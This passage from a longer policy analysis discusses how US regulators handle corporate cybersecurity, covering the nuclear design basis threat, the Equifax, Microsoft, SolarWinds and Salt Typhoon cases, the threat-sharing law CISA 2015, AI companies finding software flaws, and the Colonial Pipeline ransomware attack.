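Critics also suspected that the NRC had chosen an attacker the industry could afford to defend against. The NRC denied this and accepted that a 1987 court decision forbade it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. But it acknowledged that cost might influence the detailed guidance on how to comply. Outsiders can't judge how much difference that makes, because much of the guidance is secret.

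### A cyberattack of unstated strength

The cyber rule for reactors, section 73.54, uses the same method. The eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires an owner to give "high assurance" that certain systems are "adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the design basis threat." The owner must identify the computers that need protection, put several layers of defence around them, and be able to detect an intrusion and recover from it. Owners of existing plants had until November 23, 2009, to submit a plan for approval.

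The duty covers systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and the equipment those systems depend on. A computer that holds only the company's accounts would normally fall outside it. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to limit the rule to equipment whose failure could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC turned down the request, according to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*.

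The method is harder to apply to hackers than to gunmen. The public rule describes the armed attackers' tactics and equipment in some detail, but its cyber entry says only "a cyber attack", which could mean one by a teenager or by Russian military intelligence. The argument about weapons doesn't carry over either, because the law keeps antiaircraft missiles away from private guards but lets a company buy almost any defensive software, cut its control systems off from the internet and hire former NSA staff. Apart from the ban on hacking back, what a company can "reasonably" do on its own network is limited mainly by money and skill. The difference may be tolerable for a reactor, since its owner can isolate the few systems that control safety. A company whose business depends on sharing data with thousands of customers can't isolate its systems as easily.

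The NRC has also become less clear about whether the design basis threat includes states. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal the agency published in June, mentions in passing the design basis threat's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors." That is hard to reconcile with the NRC's 2007 position that sponsorship makes no difference. The change of emphasis may matter little for armed attackers, but it could matter a great deal for hackers, because a plant that has prepared for the best criminal hackers may still be far from ready for the best government ones.

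The same proposal would replace "high assurance" with the weaker-sounding "reasonable assurance", which the commissioners said in 2016 makes no practical difference. The eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, an alternative cyber rule for newer reactors, already uses "reasonable assurance" and scales the owner's duties to the harm an attack could do. Other changes in the proposal are more substantial. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the NRC's approval they could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces. The agency would cut about 19 percent of the controls in its main cyber guidance, to focus more on safety and security than on what it calls general cybersecurity hygiene. It expects the proposal to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all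 of it for the industry.

In the NRC (2026) announcement, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the plan as a way to focus on credible risks "without compromising security." Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a longtime campaigner for stronger reactor security, said in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (UCS, 2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money." He objected to relying on the police because officers have other emergencies to attend to, may arrive late and lack the training to fight a modern terrorist group. The NRC extended the comment period in July (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). The proposal was apparently still unfinished in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule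 as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

Plants will also have more control over their own tests. The NRC has long sent mock attackers against plants to see whether the guards can stop them. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners voted in April to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028. Owners will then lead the drills while the NRC watches. A required level of protection means little without a demanding test, and owners have an interest in tests that their own guards will pass.

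There is even less evidence about the cyber rule. No plant has filed a report under the NRC's special rule for cyber incidents, but owners have used older reporting channels instead, so the lack of these reports doesn't mean that plants weren't attacked.

### Whether losing to a state is an excuse

Outside nuclear power, companies have no general exemption for attacks by foreign enemies. Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, is a well-known example. In March 2017 it received a warning about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software it used to run websites. Equifax's security team ordered staff to install the fix within 48 hours, but, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), nobody made sure the responsible employees did so. Hackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people before Equifax noticed them that July.

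In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and most of the states. Equifax would put $300 million into a fund for consumers, pay $175 million to the states and territories, and pay the Bureau a $100 million penalty. If the consumer fund ran short, Equifax would add as much as $125 million to it. Seven months later the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

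Equifax therefore settled before the government publicly blamed China, and the settlement leaves open how a court would have treated a foreign army's involvement. But the FTC's complaint was about things Equifax controlled, including the missing fix, passwords stored in readable text, and a network with too few internal barriers. These mistakes are no more excusable because a soldier found them. The settlement gives no guidance on the harder case of a company that took every precaution its peers took but was breached through a previously unknown flaw.

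The payments were also for harm to consumers, such as the cost of watching for identity theft. A foreign intelligence service can use financial records to find officials with debts, but the settlement didn't include any money for that danger. The hypothetical manufacturer didn't buy Measure B because of the same omission. Even in a very large settlement, a company may pay for only part of the harm its carelessness did to the country.

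The 2023 break-in at Microsoft is a clearer test, because everyone involved agreed that the attacker worked for a state. A group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. With it, the hackers could forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work on business and government accounts too. The group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

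The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that Homeland Security had set up to investigate major incidents, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." Microsoft should have retired the old key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual change caused an outage. It also lacked safeguards that other large cloud companies had. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using detailed activity logs that customers paid extra for. Microsoft still could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

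The comparison with other cloud companies is the most useful part of the report, because it is far easier to judge whether a company did what similar companies were doing than whether it can stop China. The findings somewhat embarrassed Microsoft, but it paid nothing because the Board could not impose fines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before Congress for every problem in the report, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security. In January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, who were then investigating a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies.

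The case against SolarWinds tested a different duty, that of describing security truthfully to the public. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to the company's network-management software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the updates in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of telling the public that SolarWinds had good security while its staff were describing serious weaknesses.

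Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan threw out most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's argument that a law requiring "internal accounting controls" also covered cybersecurity, because the law is about financial accounting. He also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack, finding that they depended on hindsight. The surviving fraud claims concerned a security statement on the company's website from before the attack became public. The SEC dropped the rest of the case for good on November 20, 2025, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

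Even if the SEC had won, it would have established only a duty to be honest about security. The agency had more success with four technology companies that were victims of the Russian campaign. In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay penalties of between $990,000 and $4 million over claims that they had played down the attacks on them. The Russian government's role didn't protect them from penalties either. But law designed to protect investors is a poor substitute for a security standard, because a company can comply by admitting that its defences are bad.

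### Telephone companies after Salt Typhoon

By 2023 the White House had concluded that government should set more of these duties in advance. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published that March, said voluntary cooperation had brought real improvements but that the results were inadequate and inconsistent. It proposed to shift responsibility from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk, especially large technology firms. Software makers that failed to take reasonable precautions would be liable for the harm, and could not use their market power to avoid that liability by contract. Companies that followed recognised methods of secure development would get legal protection.

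Holding software makers liable has an economic logic, because one repair by a maker can protect every customer. But new liability required a law that Congress didn't pass, so agencies looked for powers in existing laws. This often went badly. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and the water industry sued, an appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

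The most revealing dispute was about telephone companies. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken deep into the networks of several large carriers. By the end of December the White House had counted nine victims. The hackers had collected records of many people's calls, listened to some conversations, and reportedly reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

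In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks. It relied on a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their premises take place only with lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that this duty also covered interception by foreign hackers, and that a carrier would be unlikely to meet it without basic measures such as changing default passwords, fixing known flaws and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed requiring communications companies to write security plans and certify every year that they were following them.

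Industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, the same day the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, the FCC's commissioners voted two to one to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority, led by Chairman Brendan Carr, decided that the January ruling had misread the 1994 law and was too vague to help carriers. They preferred cooperation and narrower rules for particular dangers, and pointed to steps the carriers had agreed to take, including faster repairs and tighter control over access. Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that unenforceable promises would not keep out state hackers.

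Carr had a fair point about the law. A provision written to stop unauthorised wiretaps in a telephone exchange is a weak basis for a general cybersecurity code, and courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch old statutes. That is a reason for Congress to write a better provision, but the reversal left nothing equally binding in place. Gomez was right that the carriers' incentives had hardly changed. The hackers spied on customers without disrupting telephone service, so much of the harm fell on the government and the people whose calls they recorded.

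### What more than 40 insiders reported

There is little good evidence on whether pressure from regulators helps. Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about the government's partnerships with the owners of power grids, pipelines, banks and other vital systems. Some partnerships worked much better than others, and the main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to the firms' own operations and the amount of regulatory pressure on them.

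Both findings fit the example of Measures A and B, in which the company needed outside pressure only to buy protection that cost it more than it gained. On this account, Salt Typhoon was a bad combination of a threat that left operations running and a regulator that gave up its main way to pressure companies.

The type of competition within an industry and the agency in charge also made a difference. Agencies did better if they had a long relationship with the industry, expertise in cybersecurity and resources to help firms. Trust mattered everywhere, and it usually began with personal relationships. A company may cooperate more readily with an agency that could compel it, so regulation seems less opposed to cooperation than many lobbyists suggest.

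The study rests on interviews and public documents, so it can't isolate the effect of regulation as an experiment would. Regulators may also have pressed hardest in industries that were already well organised, such as banking, which would make the pressure look more effective than it was. Still, Atkins and Lawson spoke to people on both sides, and their findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that voluntary partnership works equally well everywhere.

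### Four kinds of rule

Having no rule may be nearly enough for an online shop, but it fails for a telephone network or a company that supplies email to government departments, because such companies have too little reason to buy Measure B themselves. Having no rule is also less stable than it looks, because after a bad enough attack, officials improvise one from whatever old law is available, and the next administration may throw it out.

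A duty of reasonable care is more flexible. It can grow stricter as better defences become cheap, and Congress doesn't need to understand technical details such as signing keys to impose it. A company can also breach the duty while following common industry practice. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few other owners supplied them, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

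The weakness of the reasonable care standard is that judgment usually comes years later and often never comes. Equifax settled and the SEC abandoned its case, so neither case produced a final ruling that other companies could use to decide how much to spend. The standard is easiest to apply when a company ignored a warning. It provides very little guidance on how hard a company should work to keep out a state that is using an unknown flaw, which is where companies most need an answer.

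If a rule names the attacker a company must be able to withstand, the company has to meet that standard even if nobody else in its industry does, and officials can raise it as enemies improve. But the nuclear version of this rule also depends on intelligence about attackers, secret guidance, regular inspections and people who can convincingly play the enemy. A hacker's abilities are harder to specify than the size of a truck bomb, and a rule that leaves them vague gives the company a lot of discretion over how much protection to provide. Officials can also lower the standard, and much of the evidence the public would need to object is secret. The expense makes sense for a few dozen nuclear sites, but not for every small business with a database, such as a dental practice.

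Lists of controls suit those smaller organisations better. An inspector can check whether a company has backups and requires a second proof of identity at login, and the company knows beforehand what it must do. But lists go out of date, and they may require expensive work on equipment that hardly matters, as pipeline companies complained about the first security orders after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Companies can also satisfy them with paperwork. Equifax had an order to install the fix within 48 hours, and an inspector who asked only to see the order would have passed the company. To find the server that nobody had fixed, the inspector would have had to test the network itself, as the hackers did.

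## Warning companies and sharing intelligence

The warning that Equifax mishandled in 2017 came from the Department of Homeland Security. Warning companies is the job that people most often assign to the government. Even Rosenzweig, who otherwise wants the government to do little, thinks it should promote sharing threat information. The NSA can intercept a foreign hacking team's messages while the team is still choosing its targets, which no company may lawfully do, and one warning can help many companies. But it takes a lot of work to turn an intercepted message into a warning that a company can use.

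### From an intercepted plan to a usable warning

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign military unit names an American manufacturer and the server from which it plans to attack. Somebody first has to notice the message among many others and work out which company it refers to. The NSA can't check its guess against the manufacturer's network because it can't see that network.

Officials then have to protect the source. If the manufacturer blocks the server a day after the hackers mention it, the hackers may guess that someone is reading their messages and switch to another channel. The NSA would then miss their later messages, including any plans to attack other companies, so some of the secrecy that companies complain about protects them.

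To share the warning, the government must either remove the classified details or give someone at the company a security clearance. Removing the details takes time and leaves the warning with much less meaning. Treasury officials said that threat information from other agencies was typically classified and often came without any context once declassified, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by the internal auditors of seven departments and agencies.

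Few people in the private sector have security clearances. The Department of Homeland Security had 1,991 active clearances for them in 2024, according to its inspector general's audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The FBI began only 19 clearances that year for sharing threat information, though it can grant short-term access after a quicker background check. Even an executive with a clearance can't enter a classified server address into the company's ordinary firewall. The Commerce and Justice departments had the same problem because they had no way to move threat data from classified systems to unclassified ones.

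The warning then goes to companies through CISA, the FBI or an industry's own sharing centre. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged industries to set up these centres, and banks set up the first in 1999, according to *Cyber Imperative*, a 2018 paper by Brown, a lawyer who represents companies in this field. Staff at the Treasury's security operations centre told the auditors that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had become active. Parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on. Federal departments have secure lines and staff with security clearances, so an ordinary manufacturer is unlikely to get usable warnings any sooner.

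The same auditors concluded that sharing had improved and was generally timely. But they counted information as timely if an agency passed it on in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible." A warning that spent a month in declassification review could meet that test and still reach the manufacturer after the theft.

Finally, the manufacturer's staff must search their records for contact with the server, block it and look for anything the hackers left behind. Energy Department officials said companies were tired of receiving many poorly described warnings. The Commerce Department often couldn't tell whether a warning was still relevant, which matters because an attacker can replace a server quickly. A company may also mishandle a clear and timely warning, as Equifax did.

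### The 2015 Act

Companies are often the first to see an attack, but they have had reasons to keep quiet. Customers might sue over the monitoring that revealed it, competitors who shared information might face an antitrust case, and a public-records request might expose what a company told an agency. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to remove these risks. The law is usually called CISA 2015 and is separate from the agency CISA, which was created in 2018.

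The Act lets a company monitor its own systems, or have another company do so. It also lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. A cyber threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a new technique. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Before sharing either, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

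In return, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to "promptly" dismiss any lawsuit over monitoring or sharing that follows the rules. The Act also gives companies an antitrust exemption and keeps what they share out of public-records requests, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

This protection covers only monitoring and sharing, so customers can still sue over the break-in itself. The Act creates no duty to share information, and no duty "to warn or act" after receiving it. Ignoring a precise warning therefore doesn't violate the Act, though a regulator may punish the carelessness under another law. A company that never got a warning has no claim under the Act against anyone who could have sent one.

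Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Lawmakers revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again for several days (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to the end of September that also covered the earlier gap (law firm Wiley, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap spending measure then extended the Act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

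Members of both parties support a long renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law, and banks and utilities want one through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with sharing the addresses of malicious servers. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of a ten-year extension, to become the committee's chair.

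The research service warned that expiry could make companies less willing to share, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Neither has visibly happened. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. The lapses were too short to establish whether the protections matter less than their supporters believe or companies kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law retroactively, as it did.

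### Ten million indicators

Automated Indicator Sharing, the main federal system for sharing under the Act, began in 2016 and is free to join. A participant sets up a server that exchanges indicators with the government's server and can pass them straight to the participant's security equipment. The numbers in the Homeland Security audit are erratic.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
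|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared fell in 2022 largely because one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million, stopped contributing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a private cybersecurity platform joined that March. The platform supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the 2024 total probably counts many of them twice. Without the platform, that total would have been about 1.5 million.

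Only 87 of the participants in 2024 were outside the federal government, in a country with millions of businesses. The system reaches more organisations indirectly, because some participants are sharing centres that can pass the data on to their members. It costs about $1 million a month to run, and the auditors found that CISA had done too little to recruit new participants. They asked 135 participants for their opinions and heard back from ten, all private. Those they interviewed found the system useful, but participants who liked it may have been more willing to respond.

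Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* lists several reasons companies hold back from sharing information, including continuing worries about liability, how little agencies share in return, and too much low-value information. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is more positive, finding that the Act "positively contributed" to sharing and gave outsiders a readily available method that they had lacked. This slightly overstates the Act's effect, since the banks' sharing centre was already 16 years old when the Act passed.

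The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of how well the government warns companies, because a million addresses of servers that attackers have abandoned are less useful than one telephone call to the right company. Other programmes try to be more selective. In May 2024 the Treasury launched a feed of threat data chosen for financial institutions. An Energy Department programme places devices at the edge of participants' networks to collect signs of attack and share them with the energy industry. These devices give the government, with the owners' consent, some of the view into private networks that the bankers refused Alexander.

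### Fewer people at CISA

The NSA works with industry mainly through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in 2020. The center offers free help to companies with Defense Department contracts, including many small suppliers, and has since begun to work with AI developers. Its analysts exchange unclassified information with company security teams and scan for weaknesses visible from the internet. One of its services blocks connections to websites that the NSA or commercial firms consider malicious. This avoids some of the delay in responding to a threat, because the supplier doesn't have to read a warning or decide what to do about it. A hospital or film studio without a defense contract can't sign up.

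Most companies have to rely on CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The White House has asked Congress for deeper cuts. In March 2025 Homeland Security also ended an advisory council that let officials and infrastructure companies discuss threats in private. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA now sends fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology adds explanatory detail to only some newly reported software flaws. Daniel blamed both on a shortage of staff and money. This is an impression and not a count of alerts, but it is an informed one, because members of Daniel's organization use the alerts.

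It makes little sense to cut funding for public alerts and flaw records, because they are close to being public goods and small companies have no cheap substitute. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects aggressive congressional oversight of the cuts after the Democrats' victories in November.

### What companies already know

Critics doubt that the government has much worth sharing. The National Interest's *How America Can Better Leverage the Private Sector Against Cyber Threats*, written after Russia's SolarWinds hacking campaign, calls classified information "neither timely nor useful" in everyday security work. It argues that companies have far more sensors than the government and that companies shut the campaign down. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020, after finding the hackers in its own network. American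 intelligence agencies had given no public warning, although the victims included several federal departments.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from CISA. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies. It closed the service that December and shared none in 2024, because it had decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted."

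Yet some government warnings have clearly been useful. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw that could let malicious software pass as trusted software on Windows, and Microsoft released a fix before either had seen anyone exploit it. The NSA also reportedly warned Microsoft in early 2017 that somebody had stolen the attack tool later used in WannaCry. Microsoft issued a fix two months before that attack, and computers that had installed it were safe from the tool. However, the NSA had reportedly used the flaw that the tool exploited for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it.

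A small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, got a more direct warning in November 2023, when the FBI telephoned its manager to say that Chinese state hackers were in its network. The utility hadn't known. The hackers had been there for more than 300 days, so the call came very late, but it let the utility remove them before they damaged the supply of power or water.

CISA has also warned organisations when a ransomware gang has broken into their networks but hasn't yet locked their files. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023 and says that many recipients removed the intruders in time. The tips come largely from security researchers and companies rather than from intelligence agencies. The government's role here is to run an office that anyone can report to and that will call the victim.

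Wiley also credits the 2015 Act with improving the response to Salt Typhoon, but that response is weaker evidence of the Act's value. The FBI official whom the firm quotes praised telephone companies for letting in the bureau's technical teams, but those teams were giving emergency help to contain hackers who had already broken in.

The critics are therefore mostly right about classified indicators and about large companies, such as the banks that already knew of nearly all the FBI's cases, but they are wrong about Littleton and probably about thousands of other organisations with few sensors and nobody to monitor them. The National Interest article proposes giving the most important infrastructure companies an equal share in commanding national cyber defence, which would do nothing for a town utility. A call telling the utility that it is a victim and what to look for would help it more,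 and the caller could leave out how the government found out.

### Flaws that AI companies find

In 2026 AI companies took over part of the work of finding dangerous flaws in other people's software. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that generative AI can search source code for flaws. Attackers use AI too. In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and software maintainers early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI has a similar initiative, Patch the Planet. Both aim to protect critical infrastructure and open-source libraries, the freely available code that many programs reuse.

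This kind of warning avoids the worst delays in the older system. Nobody intercepted a message to find the flaw, so the finder can tell the software's maker without having to protect a source, declassify anything or require a clearance. But only intelligence about the attackers can show which foreign government is preparing to use the flaw, and against whom.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that AI companies are filling a gap left by cuts at CISA, and that the government should lead this work. The companies gain good publicity and safer software for their own use. Beyond these benefits, Ji and Lohn think, the companies' incentive is to limit their liability rather than to secure the country. They also doubt that restricting access to powerful models can do more than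 delay the threat, because competitors soon catch up and some release models that anyone can modify.

Eichensehr's worry about Microsoft's botnet takedowns applies here too, because nobody can make Anthropic or OpenAI keep examining software. The companies also choose whose software to examine first, and a little-known program that runs water pumps may matter more to the public than to either company.

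Still, private incentives are better than the government's in one respect. An AI company has no spies who want a flaw left open, and it usually has more to gain from announcing that it helped to fix one. There is also a good reason for the companies to bear much of the cost. If their models make attacks cheaper, they resemble the polluting factory in Sales's comparison, and finding flaws is part of cleaning up. For this reason, Ji and Lohn accept that the companies bear some responsibility.

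The argument for government leadership is much stronger once a fix exists. Somebody has to make sure it works and install it without breaking anything, often on old equipment that has to run all day with too few people to maintain it. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so owners who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. AI companies can write thousands of fixes, but they don't run power stations and have no authority over those who do. CISA can at least tell owners which fixes are urgent and help them plan the work, but it now has fewer people to do so.

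## Helping a company during an attack: Colonial Pipeline and other cases

A company that is warned too late, or not at all, needs help with an attack already under way. The best-known American case is the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. Colonial's pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles, from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and carries nearly half the fuel the East Coast uses. Its private owners include a division of Shell, the investment firm KKR and Koch Industries. Federal agencies helped Colonial from the first day, but they worked mostly outside its network.

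### An old account and 16,000 empty gas stations

The attackers were a criminal group called DarkSide. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive told the House that they had probably come in through an old account on the company's virtual private network, which lets staff reach its computers remotely. Nobody was supposed to be using the account. Logging in required a password but no second proof of identity, and tests of the company's defences had never revealed the account, according to Blount's sworn answers in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Blount insisted that the password was complicated. A month after the attack, investigators still didn't know how the hackers had obtained it. The committee's chairman, Gary Peters, said the hackers copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours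 before locking the company's systems.

An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had confirmed that the whole pipeline was shut. DarkSide had locked business computers. Mandiant, which Colonial hired to investigate, later found no evidence that the group had reached the separate network that runs the pumps and valves. Colonial cut off the fuel itself because it couldn't tell that morning how far the intruders had gone. Blount told senators that a one percent chance they had reached the pipeline's controls was reason enough to stop.

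Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours. The bureau brought in its DarkSide specialists in California and invited CISA to a call shortly after noon. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told senators that he didn't think Colonial would have contacted the agency if the FBI hadn't. Blount disputed this, and said the company had relied on the FBI to bring CISA in because it had so many other agencies to call, including the regulators of pipeline safety and energy markets. The White House then made the Energy Department the company's main channel to the rest of the government, and Blount briefed officials at 5 p.m. each day. He found this so useful that he asked Congress to name a single point of contact for future attacks.

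On Friday evening Blount decided to negotiate, and on Saturday Colonial paid about 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. The FBI and CISA advise victims not to pay, since ransoms attract more criminals. Blount knew this but understood that the decision was the company's alone. As far as he knew, his staff and the FBI didn't discuss paying on the first day. The company hired specialists to negotiate with DarkSide and to check that the group wasn't under American sanctions, which could have made the payment illegal.

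In return, Colonial received a key to unlock its files. Blount said the key worked "to some degree". The company also had good backups, but it needed days to check them, so Blount bought the key before knowing how much the company would need it. Nobody has shown how much sooner the pipeline restarted because of the key. A month later, Colonial was only then restoring seven of its finance systems.

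Meanwhile, drivers queued for fuel, and a few filled garbage bags with gasoline. Senator Josh Hawley put the number of gas stations that ran out at nearly 16,000. The law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*, mentions a federal state of emergency in 17 states. This was a limited measure by the agency that regulates trucking, and it let people hauling fuel drive for longer than the safety rules normally allow. Trucks could also carry heavier loads. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed the sale of fuel that didn't meet some local clean-air standards, and Homeland Security exempted particular shipments from the law that reserves domestic sea transport for American vessels.

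These waivers could only ease the shortage. Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, and a large road tanker holds around 9,000, so replacing the pipeline would have taken more than 11,000 truckloads a day. Colonial ran a few short stretches by hand, but its operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than switching the whole line to manual operation, partly because many of the workers who had once run it manually had retired. The company began restarting the full pipeline on the evening of May 12. A year later, the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, largely because Colonial had not planned properly for a manual restart.

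On June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had recovered part of the ransom, 63.7 bitcoin worth about $2.3 million. According to the department's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, agents followed the payment through bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, which works much like a password. The department didn't explain how the FBI had obtained the key. The FBI recovered 85 percent of the bitcoin but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of a bitcoin had fallen from roughly $59,000 to $36,000 in a month. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, thanked Colonial for notifying the FBI quickly. But Senator Rob Portman warned that the government would not be able to recover the money in other cases.

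### Who paid for Colonial's mistake

Colonial paid the ransom, the consultants and the cost of rebuilding its systems. Taxpayers paid for the FBI's investigation and the federal coordination. Motorists, most of whom had no contract with the pipeline, waited in queues and paid higher prices. This is the kind of harm to outsiders that Sales argues companies will neglect. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether Colonial had included the effect of an attack on consumers or the economy when it calculated what to spend on security. "I would not say that we approached it that way," Blount answered, though he added that the company had always put the safe running of the pipeline first.

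Hawley contrasted the $670 million that Colonial paid its owners in 2018 with its spending on cybersecurity. Blount could give only a total for all the company's computer systems, more than $200 million over five years. The security budget is a poor explanation for this break-in, because closing an unused account, like changing a default password, costs almost nothing, so Colonial was not refusing an expensive Measure B. A subsidy for better defences might have paid for a lot of equipment without getting the account closed.

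The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline as well as airport security, had offered the company a voluntary cybersecurity review, but it didn't take place before the attack. Blount denied refusing it and blamed the delay on the pandemic and a move to new offices. He also doubted that the review would have found the account, since it was a kind of questionnaire. He may well be right, but in that case the review was weak oversight for a company that supplied 50 million people.

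Colonial was not a case of defence against a state, though people often cite it in arguments about foreign governments. DW's *US investigators recover crypto from fuel pipeline ransom* described the hackers as believed to be based in Russia, and President Biden said on May 13 that the United States did not believe the Russian government was involved. Portman told the hearing that such gangs often work with at least the "tacit acceptance" of the governments where they live. Tacit acceptance is a good reason to put pressure on Moscow, but it isn't evidence that anyone there ordered the attack.

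The difference affects almost everything that helped. DarkSide wanted money, so it had a reason to hand over a key that worked, and it left a payment for the FBI to trace. A state attacker trying to cause a fuel shortage would have no reason to provide a key and would leave no payment to trace. It might also have damaged the pumps, which could have kept the pipeline out of service for much longer than six days. The case does support public help when one company's failure harms millions of people, whatever caused the failure. The trucking waivers, for example, would be just as useful after a foreign army's attack or an ordinary accident.

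### Orders to the pipeline companies

The attack ended TSA's reliance on voluntary measures for the most important pipelines. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on May 28, three weeks after the shutdown, and applied to companies TSA had notified that their pipelines were critical. They had to report attacks to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, and compare their defences with TSA's recommendations. TSA issued a second directive on July 19, which required "an array of cybersecurity measures" to prevent disruption, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive*. TSA could act quickly because the law lets it issue emergency directives without first consulting the public.

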